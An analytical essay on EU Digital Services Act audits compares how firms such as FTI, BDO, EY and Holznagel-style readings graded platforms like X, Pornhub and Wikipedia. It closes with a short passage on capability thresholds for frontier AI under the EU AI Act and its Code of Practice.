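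At the extreme, the binding reading has absurd results, since a platform could define "without undue delay" as 90 days, answer every complaint on the 89th and still receive a favourable conclusion. The problem with Holznagel's reading is that an auditor that prefers 48 hours to 72 has no more authority than the platform to decide which is right. He accepts that audits would become more subjective and compares disagreements between auditors to those between courts of first instance. He sees this as an advantage, because the DSA is meant to have several parties work out what diligence requires.

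The text favours Holznagel overall, but an auditor could apply his reading with restraint, giving a negative only when a benchmark falls outside any reasonable interpretation of the law and a comment when it is merely debatable. The 90-day benchmark would then fail, and Facebook's 72-hour benchmark would probably pass. Seven infringements a year would at least need an explanation.

FTI Consulting came closer to this than the other first-round auditors. To check whether X's terms and conditions were in clear and plain language, it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used. This shows that an auditor could make an open term measurable under the same regulation, though it doesn't settle whether an auditor may overrule a platform.

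The final text also left room for disagreement about who sets the audit criteria. Deloitte concluded that auditors could not substitute their own, but according to the DSA Observatory's article, the same text left it to auditors to define the criteria.

Deloitte's account shows another weakness of the binding reading. An auditor that can't apply different criteria can object only by making a remark, and Deloitte suggests that management and the auditor it chose can explore what kind of remark to make and when. The Delegated Regulation prohibits platforms from influencing audit conclusions. Some discussion is normal, since an auditor should understand a benchmark before criticising it, but negotiating the remark would come close to prohibited influence.

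### Why neither explanation fully covers the rule

If benchmarks are binding, making auditors more independent would not solve the problem, so the auditors' incentives and methods cannot fully explain it. Even an auditor chosen and paid by a public body would have to give Facebook a favourable conclusion for meeting a weak benchmark. The auditor might write sharper comments, but the grade would be the same. The Commission made the rule about benchmarks, although audit firms lobbied for it.

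Vague duties don't fully explain the result either. The benchmark matters only because the law leaves something open. If Article 20(4) set a limit of 48 hours, Facebook's 72-hour benchmark would be irrelevant. But the lack of a number in the law doesn't determine who supplies one, and the Commission could have given the task to an independent body or left it to the auditors. The problem also extends well beyond the systemic risk duties, to everyday matters such as complaints and repeat offenders.

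Restoring the draft's wording would probably not be enough. Auditors would be free to apply their own criteria, but they would still want to keep their clients, and their interpretations would carry little authority. If Holznagel is right about the current text, EY was already free to apply its own criteria when it agreed with Meta not to give legal interpretations.

Criteria from the Commission or another independent body would address more of the problem, because an auditor could then fail a weak benchmark without relying on its own view of the law. But Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. A single time limit for complaints, for instance, might be too slow for a post about tomorrow's election and needlessly fast for a dispute over an old holiday photo.

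## Do different auditors reach different conclusions on the same duty?

Different firms have judged the same duties, so the published reports allow some rough tests of whether vague wording alone explains why the audits said so little. If it does, every auditor faces the same obstacle, and their conclusions on the same duty should mostly be similar.

Vague wording in the law can still cause auditors to disagree, since one auditor may read "appropriate" more strictly than another. The most useful differences are those that don't depend on how anyone reads the duty, such as whether an auditor gives a conclusion at all, or whether it tries out a feature instead of asking a manager about it.

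In a clean test, two firms would audit the same platform for the same year without seeing each other's work. The DSA requires only one audit a year, so the available comparisons between auditors also involve different platforms or years.

### X under FTI and BDO

FTI Consulting audited X for the year to 23 August 2024. BDO, an accounting firm outside the Big Four, audited it from the next day until 30 June 2025. The duties were the same, and the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. But the firms followed different professional standards. FTI used guidelines from ISACA, an association for information systems auditors, and BDO used ISAE 3000.

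The table compares some of the conclusions in FTI's audit of X with those in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what X decided (Article 16(5)) | Positive | No conclusion |
| Publish figures on disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | Negative | Positive |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
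| Explain what most influences recommendations (Article 27(2)) | Negative | Positive |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | Negative | Positive |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider how design, algorithms and advertising affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion | Positive |
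| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | No conclusion |

BDO followed the European Contact Group's recommendation and gave no conclusion on the ten duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI had faced the same investigation and reached a conclusion on nine of the ten, but lacked evidence on the duty to handle reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. The results differed because the two firms had different policies on what to do during an investigation. Vague wording can't explain the difference, because the wording hadn't changed.

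X had already refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. DSA Observatory writes that X then replaced FTI with an auditor it "could expect to withhold its opinions". That is an inference about X's motive, and some other EU rules require companies to rotate their auditors. But X could get rid of the negative conclusions on its risk duties by hiring any auditor that followed the industry's guidance, lenient or not.

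Readers lost some specific information because of the change. FTI had examined how X's 2023 risk assessment dealt with the sale of illegal products. X listed five ways such sales could cause harm and five controls against them. FTI found that the controls didn't correspond to particular harms and that X gave no estimate of how much the controls would help, but X still halved its rating of the risk.

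FTI also asked how X knew whether its controls worked. X's only measure was the amount of prohibited content that users reported after X's own systems had missed it. This number could fall because X was catching more or because users had given up reporting, and X couldn't tell which. An auditor can see that problem without a precise definition of "effective".

FTI passed X on its advertising archive and on researchers' access to data, but the Commission later found that X had breached both duties. BDO said nothing about either duty, which didn't help readers but at least didn't mislead them.

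BDO called its overall opinion negative even though it reached no negative conclusions on individual duties, which is hard to reconcile with the Delegated Regulation. It wrote that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten duties under investigation.

### The duties on which both firms reached a view

Where the Commission wasn't investigating, BDO gave X positive conclusions on several duties where FTI had failed it. X had a year to improve, and on some duties it probably did. FTI failed X's transparency report for leaving out figures on disputes and not breaking down suspensions by cause. BDO listed these items as present in a later report, which any reader could check.

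The changed conclusion on minors is harder to attribute to improvement. FTI found that X accepted whatever age a new user entered unless it had evidence that the age was wrong. FTI praised X's process for removing users who turned out to be too young, but concluded that relying on self-declared ages could not satisfy Article 28(1).

BDO gave a positive conclusion after three steps. It asked X about the duty and noted that X had assessed the risks to minors in its 2023 risk assessment, the same document FTI had found deficient. It inspected evidence that X removes users under 13 and restricts personalised advertising for users under 18. It then checked that no users under 13 had active accounts and that X kept unsuitable advertisements from users under 18.

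These checks rely on the ages X has on record, so a search for accounts belonging to users under 13 would miss a 12-year-old who claims to be 18. The published description gives no sign of a new age check, but X cut parts of it, so BDO may have seen one that outsiders can't see.

The wording of the duty partly explains the disagreement. Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and neither firm said what would meet that standard. For its audit criterion, BDO copied out the article. FTI instead listed the kinds of information it had used, such as interviews and written statements from X. The two firms could therefore look at much the same controls and reach opposite conclusions without either having to explain why the other was wrong.

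Article 34(3) leaves much less to interpret. It requires platforms to keep the documents behind a risk assessment for three years. FTI asked X for these documents several times, didn't receive them and gave no conclusion. BDO gave a positive conclusion, writing that X's risk assessment "was preserved at least three (3) years upon completion". But X completed its first risk assessment only in September 2023, two years before BDO finished its report, so BDO could have confirmed at most that X planned to keep it for three years. BDO also describes inspecting the assessment itself rather than the supporting documents that the rule covers.

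BDO even assessed whether X had met its duty to hire an independent and competent auditor. It concluded that X had, by hiring BDO.

The two audits also differed in their recommendations. FTI had recommended a full risk assessment for each recommendation system, better measures of whether controls work, and age checks that go beyond self-declaration. In its reply to BDO's audit, X (2025) noted that BDO had made no recommendations. X's implementation report therefore contains no planned measures.

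But FTI was not always the stricter firm. Article 38 requires an option without profiling, and X had none for the system that orders replies until 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audited year ended. FTI still gave X "positive with comments", a grade only for platforms that complied, although it hadn't properly tested the new option when it finished its report. It gave X the same grade on the general duty to assess risks, even though it had called X "non-compliant" for missing the deadline.

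### Three grades for a duty nobody had tested

The clearest disagreement between auditors involves duties that platforms had not yet had to perform. Article 21 concerns disputes that users take to certified bodies outside the courts. Three firms had no such disputes to examine, and each graded the situation differently:

- FTI gave X a positive on three parts of the article in 2024, while writing that X was "unable to meet them fully at this time" because the requirements were still being defined.
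- BDO gave X "positive with comments" on the same three parts in 2025. Its only comment was that X had a process ready in case a dispute arose.
- Deloitte gave Zalando no conclusion in 2024 on duties involving these bodies.

The firms disagreed about what grade to give when there is nothing to test, not about what Article 21 means or how well the platform had behaved. Deloitte's choice fits the rules best, since the DSA tells auditors to explain what they couldn't audit. Anyone who compared only the grades would have concluded that X did better than Zalando.

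BDO also listed the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content among those with nothing to test, reporting that nothing on X triggered it in ten months. That is surprising for a large social network, and FTI's report from the year before refers to suspensions for illegal content. X may have removed such users under its own rules instead of under Article 23, but BDO doesn't explain the absence of cases.

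### Labelling paid content

Agreement between auditors can also be misleading. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post contains paid promotion and to show that declaration clearly to everyone who sees the post. The duty mainly affects influencers, who often earn money by recommending products.

Taylor Annabell of Utrecht University, writing for DSA Observatory, compared how auditors handled this duty in the first-round reports on eight social media platforms. All eight passed, four with comments. EY audited five, and Deloitte, KPMG and FTI audited one each.

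The auditors had done quite different things to reach the same result:

| What the auditor did | Platforms (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Asked management or the responsible staff | 8 |
| Opened the tool for declaring paid content | 7 |
| Inspected the tool's code | 5 |
| Checked that the tool was visible to users | 5 |
| Read the platform's policy on commercial content | 4 |
| Looked at how a sample of posts used the label | 2 |
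| Checked translations of the label | 2 |

Asking management was the only procedure common to all eight. Managers' answers are weak evidence on their own, because managers at a platform that breaks the rule are also likely to describe their system favourably. Auditors also opened the tool in every case except X, which has no tool and instead tells users to write hashtags such as #ad.

Few auditors gave enough detail for a reader to judge their tests. Only Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn, gave its sample size, which was one video. EY's report on Pinterest describes labels such as "Promoted by" but never mentions the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest offers influencers. Annabell couldn't tell whether EY had left it out deliberately or missed it.

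More thorough tests produced specific findings. EY found that people who uploaded videos from YouTube's mobile app could not declare paid content in the same way as people on a computer, and YouTube agreed to add the function. EY recommended that Facebook keep a central list of all the places where paid posts can appear, but did not recommend one to other platforms with similarly complicated services.

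FTI had a different complaint about X, that it relied on users to report undeclared advertising. Annabell argues that this misreads the duty, since Article 26(2) requires platforms to provide a way of declaring paid content but not to search for people who fail to use it. FTI also suggested that X introduce a label, but X declined, pointing out that it had passed anyway. A year later, BDO inspected the hashtags and raised X's grade to positive without comments, although X still relied on user reports.

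Vague wording helps explain why everyone passed. The article requires declarations to be "clear and unambiguous" but doesn't say how visible they must be, and none of the eight audits proposed a standard. Almost any label could therefore pass, as could a hashtag. Annabell and colleagues had earlier found the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube too hard to find or too easy to overlook.

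But the wording can't explain why an auditor inspected the code on one platform and not on another. Differences between firms can't fully explain it either, because EY's methods varied across its own five audits. EY's teams may have had different levels of access, or may just have reported their work in different detail.

The auditors' agreement on this duty ended in the second round. According to KPMG, one platform received a negative conclusion, partly because users could not label paid content in one of its features. A year earlier, EY had given YouTube "positive with comments" for what sounds like much the same gap in its mobile app.

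### Testing recommendation systems

EY's methods varied just as much when it audited recommendation systems. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared first-round audits of the duties to explain these systems, let users change their settings and offer an option without profiling. Four of the platforms he discusses were EY's clients:

| Platform | How EY checked the system or its settings |
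|---|---|
| Facebook | Read the published description of the system and looked at sample changes |
| Pinterest | Examined documents and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| YouTube | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings |

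The check on YouTube is the most informative because it compares recommendations before and after a change to the setting, so the auditor will notice if the setting does nothing. Snap's approval records could all be in order even if its setting had no effect.

The law, the audit firm, the year and the assurance standard were all the same in this comparison, so it holds more constant than the others. EY tested what users experience on YouTube and could have done so on Facebook, which weakens the defence that ISAE 3000 or the wording of the DSA kept auditors from running such tests.

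The platforms may have caused some of the variation, because they supplied the definitions. Article 27(3) requires that users be able to reach the settings "directly and easily". Pinterest defined this as one click from a pop-up shown where the recommendations appear. Snap's definition required only that the tools be available to all users. An auditor can fail Pinterest if reaching the settings takes more than one click, but would find it hard to fail Snap as long as the tools exist. TikTok cut its definition from the published report.

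Chapman found no sign that auditors had used the platforms' own research on how people respond to design changes. Platforms routinely run such studies. An auditor checking whether a setting was easy to find could have asked what share of users had found it.

X's audit shows a more ordinary reason for differences in depth. FTI had planned more testing of the options without profiling, but cut it back because the experts it needed weren't available.

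### Protecting minors on adult sites

Pornhub and Stripchat host similar content but received different audit results. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in both 2025 and 2026. Stripchat was the only one of the 23 services in KPMG's survey to receive a wholly positive audit in 2025.

Age checks were the main issue at Pornhub. In its 2026 risk assessment, the company again refused to verify ages across the whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI rejected that argument. In 2024, FTI had similarly refused to accept self-declared ages as enough at X. The firm seems to have read Article 28(1) fairly consistently across two very different services.

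The contrast with Stripchat is much weaker evidence about auditors than it looks. KPMG's survey doesn't name Stripchat's auditor. If FTI audited Stripchat too, the different results would have to come from differences between the sites or from inconsistency within the firm. Stripchat may also have had better safeguards than Pornhub.

Stripchat's perfect score is also less detailed than it appears, because its auditor graded whole articles of the law and KPMG then applied each grade to every duty within the article. The auditor didn't state an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred one.

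Outside evidence gives some reason to doubt the result. On 27 May 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat and two other pornographic sites. *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* (Lacourt, 2025) reports that the suspected breaches included weak age verification and poor assessment of the risks to children. Opening proceedings establishes only suspicion, but the Commission suspected Pornhub and Stripchat of similar failings, while their auditors reached opposite conclusions.

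The Digital Intimacy Coalition, an advocacy group, later compared the risk assessments of Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos and found that all three fell short of basic DSA standards, according to *Big porn sites fail to meet EU risk assessment standards* (Brandstätter, 2026). The coalition has an interest in finding the assessments poor because it wants the Commission to set minimum standards for them. However, it applied the same criteria to all three sites, which the audits did not.

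Conclusions on protecting minors varied widely across the whole second round. KPMG found that 52% were positive, 24% positive with comments and 10% negative, while auditors gave no conclusion in the remaining 14%. Much of this spread may reflect real differences between services, since a shop and a pornography site pose different risks to children. But KPMG also found that auditors tested inconsistently: some examined internal controls, others examined cases or data, and others did both. The Commission's guidelines on minors came out only in July 2025, too late to serve as a common standard for most of these audits.

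### Wikipedia's reversal

Wikipedia's results changed sharply without a change of auditor. In the first round, the small firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, which was the only service without a negative conclusion. In the second, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of all 23 services, about 23% according to KPMG's chart. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds, so Holistic AI must have carried out both audits.

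Comparing firms is not enough, because one firm's results for the same platform can change this much in a year. Holistic AI may have become stricter or learned where to look. Wikipedia's compliance may have got worse, or new situations, such as reports from newly appointed trusted flaggers, may have exposed weaknesses that nobody could have tested the year before.

Part of the swing may also come from how KPMG counted conclusions. Holistic AI graded whole articles in the second round, as Stripchat's auditor did, and KPMG again applied each grade to every duty in the article. Article 20, on complaints, contains six duties. If Wikipedia had failed to tell users promptly about decisions on their complaints but met the other five duties, KPMG would have counted a negative grade for the article as six negative conclusions, while an auditor who graded each duty separately would have recorded one.

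After a favourable first report, Holistic AI gave its client a higher proportion of negative conclusions than any Big Four firm gave any platform that year. This reversal also doesn't fit the simplest prediction about incentives, which is that a small firm would repeat a favourable report because it has more to lose than EY does from upsetting a client.

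## Do audits say more when the duty is more definite?

A single audit report covers dozens of duties, some definite and some open-ended, with the same auditor, client and fee. If weak audits were due entirely to the auditors' incentives and methods, the definite duties should be audited about as weakly as the open-ended ones. If they were due entirely to open-ended wording in the law, the same firms should give clear and useful answers wherever the law is definite.

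KPMG's survey of the second round of audits gives results duty by duty for 23 services. KPMG did some of those audits itself. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but its explanations need more caution, since an audit firm has an interest in blaming the wording of the law.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion | Negative in first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
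| Enforce terms and conditions proportionately and with regard to users' rights (Article 14(4)) | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Publish a short, machine-readable summary of the terms (Article 14(5)) | 65% | 13% | 22% | 0% | – |
| Publish the terms in the languages of all EU countries served (Article 14(6)) | 70% | 8% | 22% | 0% | – |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% | 15% |
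| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25(1)) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% | about 26% |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Consider how design, algorithms and advertising affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% | about 5% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
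| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% | about 5% |

KPMG gives no first-round percentages for Article 14. The first-round figure for Articles 34 and 35 is about 5% each, because X was the only one of 19 services to receive negative conclusions on them, under Articles 34(2) and 35(1).

Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people what it decided about their report without undue delay, and to explain how they can challenge the decision. "Undue" is open to argument, but an auditor can take a sample of reports and count how many people got an answer, how long it took and whether the answer mentioned an appeal. Auditors gave a plain positive or a negative conclusion on this duty at 62% of services. The figure was 37% for assessing systemic risks and 39% for reducing them, where "positive with comments" was the most common result.

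Auditors withheld a conclusion about equally often on Article 16(5) and Article 34(1), so disclaimers don't explain the gap. Among the services that received a conclusion, about nine of 17 failed on Article 16(5), compared with one of 18 on Article 34(1).

The auditors' reasons also differed. On the handling of reports, they found late or missing confirmations and forms that people without an account could not use. On the risk duties, they mostly asked for better paperwork, such as fuller records of how the platform assesses new products and why it chose a particular measure. KPMG attributes the many comments on the risk duties to their "broad and subjective interpretation" and says auditors and platforms need more guidance.

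### Definite and open duties in the same article

Article 14 allows a closer comparison, because all its duties concern the platform's terms and conditions. An auditor can check the translation duty in Article 14(6) by looking for the Maltese or Estonian version of the terms. About a fifth of the services failed that duty, and about a fifth failed to provide a proper summary of the terms.

No service failed the much vaguer Article 14(4), which requires services to enforce those terms proportionately. They may all have complied, but according to KPMG, the auditors relied mostly on processes and controls that they had examined under other articles. A platform could have all those processes in place and still wrongly delete a tenth of the posts it reviews. The vague wording made it easy to give a positive opinion, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the platforms protect free speech.

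Article 34 contains a similar contrast. Auditors were reluctant to give a plain grade on the quality of a risk assessment, but 87% of services got a plain positive for keeping the supporting documents, and no auditor withheld a conclusion.

A clear grade can still be wrong. BDO mistakenly gave X a positive grade on this duty, but the definite wording made the mistake easy for a reader to catch.

Open wording doesn't explain all the leniency on the risk duties either. KPMG noted in its survey of the first round that some platforms did not include their assessment of likelihood and impact. Under Article 34(1), platforms must consider the severity and probability of each risk, so leaving them out would be a fault on any reading of "diligently". Yet only X failed any part of the article. The missing assessments may have been in the confidential versions, but if they weren't, auditors passed over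 a defect they could have identified without interpreting the wording.

### More negatives or more breaches?

A high share of negatives may just mean that many platforms broke the rule. An auditor that catches 90% of breaches of any duty and never fails a compliant platform would give about 43% negatives on a duty that 48% of platforms breach, and about 5% on a duty that 5.5% breach. Those shares of negatives are KPMG's figures for Articles 16(5) and 34(1), but in this example the two audits are equally good.

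The Commission's findings make such a low breach rate for the risk duties hard to believe. It has fined AliExpress under those duties and reached preliminary findings on Facebook's and Instagram's risk assessments. On 26 March 2026 it also preliminarily found that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough and had put commercial concerns ahead of the risks to society (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*).

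That makes six of the 23 services in KPMG's survey, or about a quarter (XNXX had not yet published an audit). Auditors found only one failure on Article 34(1) in the second round, and Stripchat's audit that year was wholly positive. The comparison is rough, since only the AliExpress decision is final and some of the Commission's findings may concern other years.

The negatives on Article 16(5) are harder to interpret, because their share rose from 15% to 43% (from about three services to nine) while the wording stayed the same. Four services had their first published audit in the second round, so even if all four failed, at least five of the others did too.

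Auditors may have become stricter or better at testing, but a general increase in strictness doesn't fit the results for Article 16(6), the neighbouring duty to handle reports promptly, carefully and objectively. Its share of negatives fell from 36% to 14% in the same audit reports. Platforms may have sped up their decisions and neglected the messages that tell people about them. The percentages can't separate changes in platforms' behaviour from changes in auditors' tests, so they are better evidence of which duties auditors will grade than of how accurately they grade them.

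### The counterexample of manipulative design

Auditors were evidently able to fail platforms on a vague duty. Article 25(1) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It sets no threshold for "materially", and people disagree about what separates persuasion from manipulation. Yet about 26% of first-round conclusions on Article 25(1) were negative, a higher share than on Article 16(5), which is much more definite.

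Some of them may have done so by answering a narrower question. FTI Consulting objected that X had no process for identifying manipulative designs, and it could do so without deciding whether any particular button was manipulative. If most of the negative conclusions on Article 25(1) were like this, as KPMG's list of common reasons suggests, readers learned little from them about what users see on the screen.

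This only partly supports the view that vague wording explains why the audits said so little. Under Article 34, auditors mostly responded with comments to much the same fault, a missing procedure. Vague wording can't explain why that fault would be a breach of one vague duty and a suggestion for improvement under another. A negative finding on the systemic risk duties is probably more awkward for the client, which would fit the explanation based on auditors' incentives. The auditors may also have thought that a platform can assess risks well without a formal procedure.

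In the second round, the share of negative conclusions on Article 25(1) fell to 5%, a single platform. Many platforms may have written the procedures their auditors had asked for. But X, one of about five services that failed in the first round, was no longer counted as a negative because BDO withheld its conclusion during the Commission's investigation. Auditors reached no conclusion on 15% of services, so the fall overstates the improvement.

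The one remaining negative may be more informative than several of the earlier ones. According to KPMG, the auditor objected to the platform's infinite scrolling and its time-limited promotional offers. KPMG doesn't name the platform, but readers of the audit learned which features the auditor considered manipulative and could look at them. The auditor took a position on infinite scrolling while the question was still open, before the Commission objected to it on Facebook and Instagram in July 2026.

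### Definite duties that are expensive to meet

Definite duties also tend to be cheap to meet. A platform can translate its terms or automate a message without losing revenue, while redesigning a recommendation system could cost it a lot. An auditor that wanted to keep its client would therefore be strict on many of the same duties as an auditor that wanted clear criteria. Duties that are definite but commercially sensitive help separate the two explanations.

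Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling, is one of the more definite duties. In the first round, 22% of the conclusions on it were negative, which counts against the idea that auditors never fail a client where money is at stake. However, at least one of the failures, the missing opt-out on Facebook Dating, was easy to see and concerned a minor product.

Unlike the first round, the second had no negative conclusions on Article 38. It also had none on Article 27(3), the duty to let users switch feeds easily. On that duty, 80% of conclusions were positive and 20% were positive with comments. No auditor withheld a conclusion on it, so Facebook and Instagram must have passed unless their auditor left the duty out.

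Yet a few weeks before those reports came out, the Amsterdam court provisionally ruled against Meta on this duty. Unless Meta had changed the design since the audited year, a favourable conclusion was probably wrong.

Article 28(2), which bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling, is another fairly definite rule that affects revenue. No service failed it in the first round, although 17% received comments. Solarova and colleagues studied this duty and the duties on feeds at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found significant inconsistencies in how auditors had assessed these duties.

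Several platforms have since made the ban easier to audit by showing no advertisements to minors at all. The auditor no longer has to work out whether an advertisement was based on profiling, because any advertisement on a minor's account is a fault. In the second round, auditors found some technical errors that had let advertisements through. Showing no advertisements to minors still doesn't help a 14-year-old whose account gives an age of 20. Even a definite rule about minors depends on a judgement about who is a minor, and the platform usually makes that judgement first.

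### The 2025 guidelines on protecting minors

Duties that differ in wording always differ in other ways too. But on 14 July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on a single duty, Article 28(1). The article still requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors, but platforms and auditors now have a much longer description of what those measures might be.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, describes the main recommendations. Many of them suggest an obvious test:

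| Recommendation | A possible audit test |
|---|---|
| Keep location tracking and access to the camera, microphone and photos off by default | Open an account as a 15-year-old and read the settings |
| Don't switch on AI features by default or encourage minors to use them | Use the same account and record when a chatbot appears |
| Don't rely on self-declared age alone | Try to sign up with a false date of birth |
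| Review the risks to minors and rate the platform low, medium or high | Repeat the rating from the same evidence and compare |
| Choose a method of checking age that is appropriate and proportionate | No simple test; the auditor still has to weigh safety against privacy |

Outsiders can already do some of this. *Private by Default, Protected by Design?* (2026), by the Austrian institute ÖIAT, compares Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok with the guidelines. An auditor has better access than ÖIAT and could make the same comparison in more depth.

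The guidelines aren't binding, so a platform can depart from one without necessarily breaking the law. Compact suggests that platforms could adopt them as benchmarks on a "comply or explain" basis, with the auditor challenging the explanations. This would fit the Delegated Regulation, which requires auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. A platform that adopted the guidelines would give its auditor a stricter and more detailed standard than "appropriate and proportionate", and one that declined would at least have to say what it does instead.

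Auditors could have judged platforms' conduct against the guidelines in hardly any of the second-round audits. Google's audited year ended on 31 May 2025 and X's on 30 June, both before the guidelines were published. EY had the guidelines for the last six weeks of its work on Google's reports, which it finished on 27 August, but it was judging earlier conduct. The 2024 and 2025 reports therefore show how auditors handled the duty without the guidelines, and the 2026 reports are the first that could show a difference.

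| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit criteria | At X, FTI listed the information it had used but stated no standard | At X, BDO copied out the article | Most companies now compare their own child protection with the guidelines |
| Tests | No consistent approach across auditors; at X, FTI examined how the service learns a user's age | No consistent approach across auditors; at X, BDO relied on the ages X had on record | No survey of methods yet |
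| Conclusions | 10% negative, 11% positive with comments | 10% negative, 24% positive with comments, 52% positive, 14% none | FTI failed Pornhub again |

The number of comments more than doubled between the first two rounds, though the guidelines were not yet in force in the years those rounds covered. In many of the comments, auditors recommended better age checks, mainly at pornography sites and marketplaces. So they were moving towards the Commission's position on their own, or perhaps had read its draft.

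The share of negatives stayed at 10%, or about two in each round, but the services receiving them changed. FTI gave at least one of the negatives each time, to X in 2024 and to Pornhub in 2025. X passed once it had a different auditor. Before the guidelines, whether a service failed this duty seems to have depended heavily on which firm audited it.

FTI rejected self-declared ages at X a year before the Commission did, so a determined auditor could reach that conclusion from the vague wording alone. Other auditors could reach the opposite conclusion from the same wording, but the guidelines now make it much harder to defend.

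### What the 2026 reports can show so far

Most of what is known about the third round concerns the platforms rather than their auditors. Scott and Jahangir report that Meta describes the guidelines as "fully integrated" into its protection of children. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. An auditor could start from either platform's report, for example by checking Meta's claim one default setting at a time. But a platform's statement that it follows the guidelines doesn't show that its auditor tested whether it does.

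The known audit result, FTI's second negative for Pornhub, can't show an effect either, because the first came before the guidelines applied.

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to interpret, because the Commission began enforcing the same guidelines during the audited year. It used them to evaluate the four pornography sites, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). In July it cited them against TikTok, where anyone can see the posts of minors who set their accounts to public, and the main feed can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) argues that TikTok should change these accounts' default settings.

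Enforcement may also explain Snapchat's new attention to criminal recruitment as much as the guidelines do. In March the Commission opened proceedings over that risk, along with grooming and the sale of drugs and vapes (*Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*, 2026). Snapchat had received no negative conclusions in its 2025 audit.

These cases could leave readers with fewer audit conclusions on protecting minors than before. Clearer guidelines make it easier for the Commission to bring a case, and many auditors give no conclusion on a duty while a case is open. In 2025, auditors gave no conclusion on Article 28(1) for this reason at about three services, all of them social media. If Snapchat's auditor follows the same practice, there will also be no conclusion on Article 28(1) for Snapchat, which is popular with teenagers.

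The reports still to come may differ from those already out, so leaving them out can make the group look better than it is. KPMG's count of the second-round reports did not include Temu's or XNXX's, which were not yet out. Both were probably late because they had joined the scheme after the others, but the Commission has since fined Temu and reached preliminary findings against XNXX.

A fairer test would compare the change on Article 28(1) with the change on a duty that received no such guidelines. In 2025, 62% of services got either a plain positive or a negative grade on Article 28(1), compared with 39% on Article 35(1). If those figures rose to 80% and 45% in 2026, the increase for Article 28(1) would be 12 percentage points larger. With about 21 services in the count, that difference is only two or three services, and a couple of new investigations or a change of auditor could produce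 it. The wording of the criteria and the description of the tests will be better evidence than the grades, particularly where the same firm audited the same platform in both years.

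## How definite are capability thresholds for frontier AI models?

The Commission's guidelines on minors made one vague DSA duty easier to test by describing what a platform should do. AI developers have tried something similar with their most capable models. They name a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decide what they will do once a model has it.

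In its simplest form, a capability threshold is a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before releasing it, or in some cases before developing it further. A developer can test whether a model crosses the threshold before release, because a model can cross it without anyone having misused the model. A platform's effect on an election, by contrast, appears only once people use the platform.

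### What the AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

These duties are about as open-ended as those in the DSA. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, wording close to that of the DSA's Article 34. Article 55 doesn't set a threshold for dangerous capabilities or say how much risk may remain. An auditor working only from this article would be in much the same position as the DSA auditors of 2024.

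The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. The Code singles out four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

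For each of these, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Under the Code, the developer decides where each tier begins.

The AI Act also has a threshold for computing power, which does a different job. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

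*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it would be over the line.

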